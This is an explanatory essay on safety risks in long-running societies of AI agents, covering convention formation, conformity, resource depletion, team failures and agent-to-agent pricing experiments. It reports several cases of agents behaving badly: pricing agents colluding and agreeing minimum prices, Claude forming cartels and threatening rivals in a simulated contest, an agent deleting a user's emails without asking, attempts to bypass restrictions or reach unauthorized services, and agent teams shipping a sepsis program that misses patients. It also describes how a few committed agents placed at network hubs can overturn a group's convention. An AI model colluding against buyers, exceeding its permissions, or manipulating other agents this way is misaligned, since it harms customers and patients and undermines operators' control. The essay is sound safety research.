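# The safety risks of running long-lived autonomous AI societies

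## What is a long-running AI society, and why would anyone run one?

A long-running AI society is a group of AI agents that share an environment, interact repeatedly, remember one another, and run for days or weeks without anyone resetting them or their world. Researchers build these societies to study how agents behave over time. Companies build them to forecast opinion or do work, and some have formed on the open internet. In each case, people supply a setting and some tools, then give little further direction.

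### How a single agent works

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model plus a "harness", ordinary code wrapped around the model. The model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, and in most agent societies the weights stay fixed for the whole run. Without a harness, the model does nothing until someone sends it text, and it keeps nothing afterwards.

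The harness runs the model in a loop. It assembles a prompt that describes the agent's role, situation and available actions. The model answers with text, which may include a request to search the web or send a message. The harness carries out that request through a tool (such as a browser, an email account or a command line), adds the result to the next prompt, and calls the model again. No human has to type anything between steps.

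A model keeps nothing between sessions, so a long-running agent needs persistent memory, which is text or data that it writes in one session and can read in later ones. AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest, has 15 agents, each with its own computer. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), each agent ends a session by summarising what happened and adding the summary to a text document. An agent can therefore behave differently on its hundredth day than on its first, even with the same weights, because the text it works from has changed.

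### What changes when nobody resets the world

When agents share a world, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. If the world also persists, messages, files and rules accumulate, and new agents inherit them.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by a team at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, shows this on a small scale. Its agents live on a grid, look for food, reproduce, and die when their energy or their fixed lifespan runs out. They can also leave written notes, which may last indefinitely. When another agent steps onto the same square, the note's text enters its prompt. One agent left markers to find its own way around the grid, and others later used them to navigate and gather food.

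Those markers illustrate the main terms. A behaviour is emergent when it arises from interaction between agents and no single agent's instructions contain it. Building the markers was emergent because the rules of the grid allow notes but don't assign any agent to build signposts. Culture means the norms, beliefs, practices and artefacts that agents pass on to one another and that outlast any one exchange. The markers count as culture because other agents adopted them. If the agents had also come to expect one another to keep the markers accurate, that shared expectation would be a norm. The world is open-ended because it has no fixed task or end state and the agents' activity sets its direction.

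*TerraLingua* points out that when the models' weights are frozen, any growth in complexity has to come from the shared environment. So the culture of such a society is stored mostly in notes, memories and message logs, which someone can in principle read or delete.

The word "emergent" is easy to overuse here. Van Duijn's textbook warns that it is hard to tell which patterns arise between agents and which the models retrieve from the human writing they were trained on. Signposts are one example, since they appear often in any language model's training text.

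*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) uses "open-ended" in a stricter sense, for a system that keeps producing things an observer finds both novel and learnable. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2025) defines both conditions in terms of prediction error. Consider an observer who has read everything a society wrote up to day 10 and nothing since. The society's output is novel if, for any later day, there is a still later day whose notes she predicts less accurately. It is learnable if someone who kept reading until day 30 predicts the notes of day 40 better than she does, which would not happen if the notes were noise. A society without a task may satisfy neither condition, because its agents can repeat themselves. If it does satisfy both, someone who inspects it only once will get worse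 at predicting what it produces later.

### Smallville and Project Sid

Artificial societies are older than language models. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to programs such as Sugarscape (1996), whose agents followed fixed, hand-written rules. From 2023, a language model could make the agents' decisions instead.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents into Smallville, a cartoon town with a café, a college and a pharmacy, and ran it for two game days. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. Its harness recorded everything the agent perceived in a running list called the memory stream. When the agent had to act, the harness scored each entry by how recently the agent had used it, how important the model had rated it (from 1 to 10), and how closely its meaning matched the present situation. The harness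 then put the top entries into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the agent also condensed recent entries into broader conclusions, called reflections, which were added to the same list.

The researchers then gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave another a crush on a neighbour. They scripted nothing else about the party. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew of it, and the researchers traced that knowledge to conversations in the agents' memories. The invitation reached 12 agents, and five came. Three of the absentees cited other commitments, and the other four had expressed interest but never planned to go. The experiment was a modest success that cost thousands of dollars and took several days of computing.

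The agents were so agreeable that Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even when it didn't suit her character, and over time her stated interests moved towards those of the other agents.

A year later, *Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, placed agents in the video game Minecraft, with more than 1,000 in the largest runs. Runs of that size overloaded the game server and left agents intermittently unresponsive, so the findings come from smaller ones. In runs of about four hours, Altera tracked who liked whom among some 50 agents. In 20-minute runs, 25 agents paid roughly 20% of their goods in tax, as the law required, then about 9% after three anti-tax agents campaigned and a vote cut the rate. When Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the vote, payments did not change, which suggests that the agents were responding to the written law and not just to the campaigning.

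The results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents. Different towns took up different themes, such as environmentalism in one and pranks in another. Altera also included 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with strong instructions to convert others, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. That rise deserves some suspicion, because Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, whatever the reason, and never removed anyone from the count, so the total could not fall. Altera conceded that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

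Both projects are history now, and three kinds of society have followed them:

- **Instrumented simulations** are worlds that researchers record in detail, such as the 50-agent world in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), where the researchers test copies of the agents outside the world so as not to disturb it, or the fifteen-day towns of Emergence World.
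- **Open agent networks**, such as the social platform Moltbook, let large numbers of agents post, comment and vote on the live internet.
- **Teams of agents at work** share files, tools and messages while they write code, run business processes or, in AI Village, build a video game together.

### Why people run them

The reason most relevant to safety is that short tests may miss important behavior. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compare the usual evaluation to an exam, in which an agent does one bounded task in a clean setting and gets a score within hours. A business that leaves an agent running for half a year needs to know how the agent behaves in month six, among other agents that the business did not choose. Problems can develop without anyone attacking the agent. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes agents whose harmless routine work gradually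 made access to sensitive credentials look normal, while their growing memory diluted the cues that would have prompted caution.

However, a long run, like a short one, needs a control group to show what caused a trend. In one comparison in the same paper, on a stream of emails, the measured trend rose both for agents with memory and for agents without it. The rise came from changes in the emails over time rather than from memory.

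Social scientists have a different use for these worlds. Park and colleagues suggest using them to test theories or social platform designs that would be difficult or risky to test on people. Najarro and colleagues want to let a convention emerge from simple interactions, then change one condition and run the simulation again, which nobody can do with a real town. These experiments are limited because agents are not people, and Park's team say that simulations should never replace real human participants.

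Others hope these societies will make discoveries. Most AI systems optimise a fixed goal and settle on a solution, whereas evolution and science keep producing things nobody specified. The *TerraLingua* team hope that open-ended systems could speed up work on drugs, energy and new materials. Developers also want new training data because they have already used most of the internet, and van Duijn and colleagues describe agent societies as a source of it. The benefits are uncertain. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, an open-ended search program (not a society), which needed about a million iterations to find one useful packing method. TerraLingua's agents have so far written food maps, energy-sharing protocols and manifestos, which are mainly of interest to people who study such agents.

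Some companies simulate societies to make money. Artificial Societies, a London company, builds populations of AI personas modelled on real individuals and tells banks, consultancies and consumer brands how people might react to a message. The researchers who built Smallville founded a similar firm, Simile, and a third, Aaru, works with political campaigners. Shaastra reports that these companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars. Their products are not necessarily open-ended, though. The co-founder of Artificial Societies compares his system to a conductor who guides the orchestra instead of letting the players negotiate among themselves. This approach gives the agents much less room to set their own direction.

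### The worry, in three claims

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) described the basic difficulty before anyone had built a society of language-model agents. People value open-ended systems for their surprises, but surprises are hard to control. The paper imagines a scientific community that shares everything freely and will sooner or later publish a better weapon, and another that answers to a central agency and discovers much less. For AI societies, this worry consists of three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

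1. **The culture may be harmful.** Sheth and colleagues argue that agents can each be well behaved and still interact in ways that produce a bad result overall. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) goes much further, with a theoretical argument that no society can keep evolving by itself, stay completely isolated and also keep its safety intact. The argument concerns agents that optimise themselves on data from their own interactions, which most present societies do not do.
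2. **People may fail to understand it.** Small early events can cascade, so that nobody can reproduce a given outcome or say what caused it. Against this, Najarro and colleagues point out that the agents communicate in ordinary language, so an observer can read the record and even question them. They add that an agent's account of itself may be incomplete or deceptive and needs checking against other evidence.
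3. **People may fail to stop or correct it.** Sheth and colleagues relate how an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, began deleting a user's emails. The harness had run short of working memory and dropped an earlier instruction to ask before acting, and the user could not halt the agent remotely. In its own account of its experiments, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company behind the fifteen-day towns concludes that neural methods alone offer no reliable way to bound such agents.

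An AI society's culture is a serious risk only if it does harm and people either fail to notice the harm or fail to act in time. A nasty culture isn't a serious risk if people can read it and switch it off, and neither is an unreadable culture that does no harm. Harm, failure to notice and failure to act are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

It also matters whether the harm reaches real people. In TerraLingua, an agent called being11 repeatedly took energy from being14, which took some back, and being11 then created a log of their mutual thefts. No person lost anything, whereas the owner of the inbox did. Park's team chose a game world partly because errors there were unlikely to hurt anyone, but a society can affect the outside world through tools that use the live internet, people who act on what it produces, and text that is later used to train another model. Misconduct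 inside a simulation may still be a warning about conduct outside it. It is harder to say how strong the warning is, because van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent can behave badly simply by playing its role too well.

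## How do shared habits and beliefs form among AI agents?

The claim that an AI society's culture may be harmful assumes that agents can form a culture and that it can develop in ways nobody chose. Researchers who study human culture have a standard account of how this happens, and most of it applies to agents.

### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes culture as evolving when three conditions hold: members of a group differ in what they do or believe (variation), they pass some of it on (transmission), and some habits or beliefs spread more readily than others (selection). An AI society can meet all three conditions without anyone designing it to.

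Agents' behaviour varies partly by chance. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two identical agents with identical prompts can answer differently. Agents also have different roles, memories and neighbours, and in some societies they run on different models.

Habits and beliefs spread among AI agents when one agent's text enters another's prompt, through a message, a shared document or, as in TerraLingua, a note left on the ground. Persistent memory lets a habit outlast the conversation. Agents often copy inexactly because they tend to reword what they read.

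Selection can favor some habits over others without anyone judging the habits themselves. In Smallville, only an agent's top-ranked memories reached its prompt, so a habit that kept coming up had more chances to shape what the agent did next. On a social platform, votes can decide which posts other agents read. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) expect selection to occur as companies deploy more agents, keeping those that perform well and replacing the rest. A habit can be favored in any of these ways and still be mistaken or unsafe.

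### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose 1% of agents end each task by writing a checklist, the other 99% write a paragraph, and agents copy the checklist 10% more readily. The odds of the checklist (the number of agents who use it divided by the number who don't) start at 1 to 99. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.1, so after n rounds they are 1.1ⁿ/99. Half the population uses the checklist when the odds reach 1, which takes n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds.

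The checklist's spread is easy to miss at first. Fewer than 3% of agents use it after 10 rounds, about 10% after 25, half after 48, and 99% after about 96. If a round lasts an hour, someone who checks on the first evening will see almost no change, but half the agents will be using the checklist after two days.

This model leaves out chance, among other things. In a society of 100 agents, a habit held by 1% has a single holder. If the number of agents who carry the habit on from each holder averages 1.1 per round but varies randomly, that habit dies out about four times in five. The model also assumes perfect copying, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues note that transmission often loses information. If about 9% of holders dropped or garbled the checklist each round, the loss would cancel its advantage.

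It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, and that the advantage stays at 10% however common the checklist becomes. But the advantage of many habits depends on how many others share them. Driving on the left, for example, is a bad idea unless other drivers do it too. Such a habit starts at a disadvantage and spreads only once enough others share it, so a model with a small, steady advantage doesn't describe it.

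### The naming game

Conventions are habits that are useful only when others share them. Sociologists have long studied them with the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

Most runs had 24 agents, all on the same model. Software picked two at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the payoff. The prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention the group or the fact that an agent's partner kept changing.

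Groups on all four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. A group of 200 agents also agreed on one letter. In a version with two letters, agents on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. As a result, when a letter got slightly ahead by luck, it matched more often and more agents kept it, until it replaced the rest.

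More surprisingly, when agents could choose only Q or M, all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, even though a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. All the Llama 3 groups also settled on M, as did 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14, which chance alone could produce.

The preference came from how agents responded to their history. Agents that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. These figures would be equal if agents treated the two letters alike. The bias appears only once an agent has a history, so testing agents with empty memories cannot reveal it.

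### What group size changes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents without running a language model for every move, which would have taken a lot of compute. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 possible memories. The team recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each of these memories, then simulated groups from those probabilities. They used eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman".

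Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Single agents on all four models started out nearly the same, but groups on two of the models favoured "her" over "his", and groups on the other two favoured "his".

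Luck mattered less as groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. But large groups do not always agree. Llama groups above a certain size never settled on either "old" or "young". *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports on another experiment, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in which agents could see the state of the whole group and converged only below a critical group size that varied by model.

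A large society of AI agents can be more predictable than a small one, but forecasting its behavior requires knowing how the model would respond to every possible history. Nobody can list all the possible histories for an agent with months of notes.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention was. They started groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest minority that switched the whole group to its letter. The "stronger" letter is the one that groups favoured when they started without a convention.

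| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure, while Llama 2 groups switched only when two thirds of their members were committed to the alternative. In experiments with people, the share needed was about 25%. The results are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five and the researchers ran that test only three times, compared with ten for the others. Still, the results vary too widely for AI agents to have a single tipping point.

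Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the test with small open models and could estimate a tipping point for seven of them. Two flipped with a committed minority of 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, even a committed minority of 40% failed to cause a flip.

All of these groups were fully mixed, meaning that any agent could meet any other, but real societies have hubs, members with far more contacts than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks with hubs. The agents were built from response probabilities that Flint's team had recorded. On the most uneven network, the committed agents needed to make up 16% of the population (the median across models and word pairs) to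 overturn a convention if they were placed at random, 35% if they had the fewest contacts, and only 3% if they occupied the hubs. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed groups, though Llama's stronger conventions were harder to overturn on a network.

An attacker of this kind needs only a few stubborn agents in well-connected places, and doesn't have to hack anything or trick another agent into disobeying its instructions. However, these simulated agents choose between two words and remember only their last five interactions. An agent with a long memory and a reason for its habit might be much harder to influence, or easier, and these experiments don't show which.

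### Did the agents negotiate, or did they already agree?

Bin Tareaf's study also raises a doubt about this whole line of research. Conventions formed in ten of the twelve models he tested, and in six of them the agents agreed by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which his test could detect a convention. He had full records for five of those six, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always by choosing the first name in the list. The agents ran on identical models and made the same choice from the start, so no convention had spread between them.

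Every agent had seen the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models still reached agreement, and on the same name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. So the agents did negotiate, and a shared leaning towards one label helped them agree quickly. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list position can't explain their result.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised a broader doubt in 2025, arguing that such results look exactly the same as a model repeating experiments from its training text. Ashery and colleagues partly answer this in their supplement. They replaced the letters with random six-character strings for which the model had no initial preference, and groups still favoured one string over the other. An agent could not have learned from its training text which of two random strings to pick. It could have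 learned to stick with whatever works, though, so that part of the objection stands. This matters less for safety than for social science, because a society that imitates how people form conventions still ends up with conventions.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects instead that the experimenters rewarded the agents for matching. Agents that earn points for agreeing will tend to agree, so the results are little evidence of what they would converge on without a score. An agent that buys supplies for a company, for example, has instructions such as "get a good deal" but earns no points.

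They also doubt that every such convention counts as a norm. Their definition requires that agents sustain the behaviour by affecting things that matter to one another, and that a second group in similar conditions could end up with a different behaviour, as countries drive on different sides of the road. The small naming-game groups meet this definition, though weakly. Groups above Flint's threshold don't, because they always end on the same word. I think this distinction is useful for prediction, but it isn't reassuring, because a bad habit that every group is bound to adopt is worse than one that only some groups adopt.

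Researchers can also easily mistake the cause of a shared pattern. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared matched simulations with and without a single added rule of behaviour. In one simulation, meant to show generosity spreading from agent to agent, the rule changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what a partner did, so contagion could not have caused that change. A claim that a habit spread through a society needs such a comparison, or at least a record of which agents read what and when.

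### Beliefs and the pull of the majority

Beliefs can spread among AI agents without rewards or punishments. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2025) took questions that models answered correctly on their own, then showed the models a discussion in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer, more so when the majority was larger or when they were less sure. The other participants were only text in the prompt, so they could not reward or punish anyone.

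A model might follow a majority because the others probably know something, or because it acts as though their approval matters. Bito and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by using questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more under higher social pressure, such as when their votes carried their names or the others were colleagues they would work with again. The experiment offered no points for agreeing, so the tendency most likely came from training.

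*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how a group's opinion affected an agent's choice between two opinions, for three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preference for one opinion tended to weaken. Once a mistaken belief has a majority in such a group, each agent that consults the others becomes more likely to adopt it.

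### Evolving strategies: the donor game

The experiments so far concern a single word or opinion. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game to try to evolve whole strategies. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. Every round, the software pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. No pair meets twice, so an agent can't repay a favour directly and can only look at how its partner has treated others.

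After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment runs for ten generations. It is a clear example of cultural evolution because strategies vary and those of the richer agents are passed on.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and developed increasingly elaborate rules for refusing free riders. GPT-4o groups grew less trusting. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups did better than GPT-4o groups but developed little that was new. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, Claude groups did so sparingly and earned more, whereas Gemini groups punished too much and lost resources. Runs with the same model also diverged, depending on the strategies they happened to start with.

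Those models are now obsolete, and the ranking is not evidence about their successors. The result still matters because the same rules and starting wealth led to different cultures. Later experiments by Bin Tareaf give a reason to be careful about punishment. Agents contributed to a shared pot, and the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. Among people, it usually raises them.

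### Why none of this is harmful in itself

Good habits spread among agents by the same process as bad ones. TerraLingua's signposts, a shared file format and a rule about who edits a document first are all conventions, and a group of agents without conventions would waste much of its effort on misunderstandings. Even agents' strong tendency to follow the majority can help when the majority is right.

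This process does not necessarily lead to good outcomes. Anagnou and Salge cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects. Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) saw a version of this with language-model agents. In two of ten runs that began with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful, nearly all agents cheated, and those who punished cheaters were punished for it. Cooperation can also be bad for outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want agents to cooperate against people.

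If a small committed minority of agents at the hubs of a network can replace a good convention with a bad one, an operator who notices a bad convention could try the same method to replace it with a good one, at least while the operator still controls the hubs.

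## Can agents that behave well alone do harm together?

Developers mostly test a model one agent at a time. In its July 2026 system card, the safety report released with a new model, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated audit. Internal monitoring caught the model trying to bypass restrictions or access unauthorized services in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked.

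A low error rate in one agent doesn't tell us how a group will behave, because testing an agent alone can't show whether its copies would make the same error at once. Suppose an agent makes a certain bad decision 1% of the time, and 30 copies of it work side by side. If their errors are independent, the chance that 18 or more make that decision at once is less than one in a billion billion billion. If something in their shared situation triggers the error in every copy or in none, the chance is one in a hundred.

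Some harms require more than one agent, such as sellers fixing prices or a programmer sabotaging a rival. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that a model's good behaviour can justify deploying it only if that behaviour continues when the model interacts with other well-behaved systems.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether agents that behave well alone do harm together. Its experiments used several generations of Claude, whose Sonnet, Opus and Mythos tiers run roughly from less to more capable. The timed runs lasted only four to twelve hours, so they show what agents do before they have much shared history, rather than how long-running societies behave.

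### Copies of one model make the same choice

In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those on similar projects still ran into similar failures.

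The tendency that produced duplicate branch names did more damage when agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000. Frequent requests are a sensible tactic for an agent that has the queue to itself, and a test of one agent would probably find nothing wrong with them.

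Random choice seems an obvious cure, but it works less well than one might expect. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out the best case. If N agents choose independently among K options, all with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N−1)/K).

If 30 agents each pick a branch name at random from 1,000 equally likely names, the chance that all the names differ is about 64%, so at least two agents would pick the same name more than a third of the time. Language models favor some names over others, which makes a clash more likely.

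Yuan and colleagues also had two agents collect eight balls without communicating, where an agent got a ball only if the other didn't reach for it. With randomness switched off, the agents never finished. They reached for the same ball, collided, corrected themselves in the same way and collided again. Naming one Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the agents couldn't tell from the labels which balls each should take. The agents succeeded when each one derived a division of labour for the whole team from what both could see, then took the part that matched its label. Their similarity now helped, since they tended to arrive at the same division. On the researchers' own benchmark, this method had a 99.6% success rate, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

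So this failure depends partly on design. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than its copies of Claude did, because they will have different backgrounds and some will be other models.

### GovSim and the shared lake

The crowded queue is a new case of an old problem that researchers have already tested on language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number, up to that limit. The agents can safely take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

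Most of the 15 models never kept a shared resource going for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

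Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), many groups running on models from 2025 and 2026 failed to last in a similar world. Better reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models built for reasoning contributed less to a common pot than other models and avoided paying to punish those who gave nothing.

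### Sellers that stop competing

In the shared lake, agents do badly because they fail to cooperate. In a market, they can harm other people by cooperating too well.

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

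Economists have a standard explanation of how sellers can collude without communicating. Suppose n sellers can see one another's prices and share a total profit of Π each round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the others takes all of Π once, but then they retaliate and nobody earns anything. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, keeping the price high is worth (Π/n)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth Π. High prices therefore hold when δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

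By this reasoning, collusion should get harder as sellers are added, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) broadly supports this. Its agents held prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a seller that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method that couldn't interpret the model's cooperative pricing. Collusion is therefore a greater concern in markets where the sellers use similar agents.

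The sellers' instructions also affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with two prompts, neither of which asked for collusion. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it reminded agents that lower prices sell more. With the long-run profit prompt, they were sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found high prices even where the goods were identical and the cheapest seller took the whole market, though only under some set-ups.

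Training can also create or remove the behaviour. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

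Each seller in these games did what its owner asked, and the buyers bore the cost. An inspector reading one seller's instructions would find an ordinary request to make money.

### Groups that know the answer and choose wrongly

People often add agents hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Anthropic tested this with a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held further facts that should have led the group to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

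Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had the information they needed but failed to use it in discussion. Human groups fail in the same way. People keep returning to what everyone already knows, and whoever holds the decisive fact either never mentions it or gives up once the others agree. Pressure to agree with the majority, described earlier for agents that meet a unanimous wrong answer, can add to the problem.

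Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help here, but it would hurt when the dissenter is lying. In a companion experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic argues that people handle this problem with institutions such as courts and peer review, which agents lack. A long-running society might develop similar institutions because its members can remember who misled them, but these runs were too short to test this.

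### Nobody's job

Groups of agents do well on work that can be divided into independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned areas on their own found 21. The group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both was worthwhile.

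Building a single program was harder. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and every game was bad. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, then abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

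Agents that edit only their own files avoid clashes, but then nobody may be responsible for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sick patients in the 100-patient test and discharging everyone else brings the average to $1,445.

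Teams faced with that choice accepted many more missed cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will do well on another.

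Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others, best explains the sepsis results. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and allowing for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. On the news task, this explanation clearly fit only one model. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety document first.

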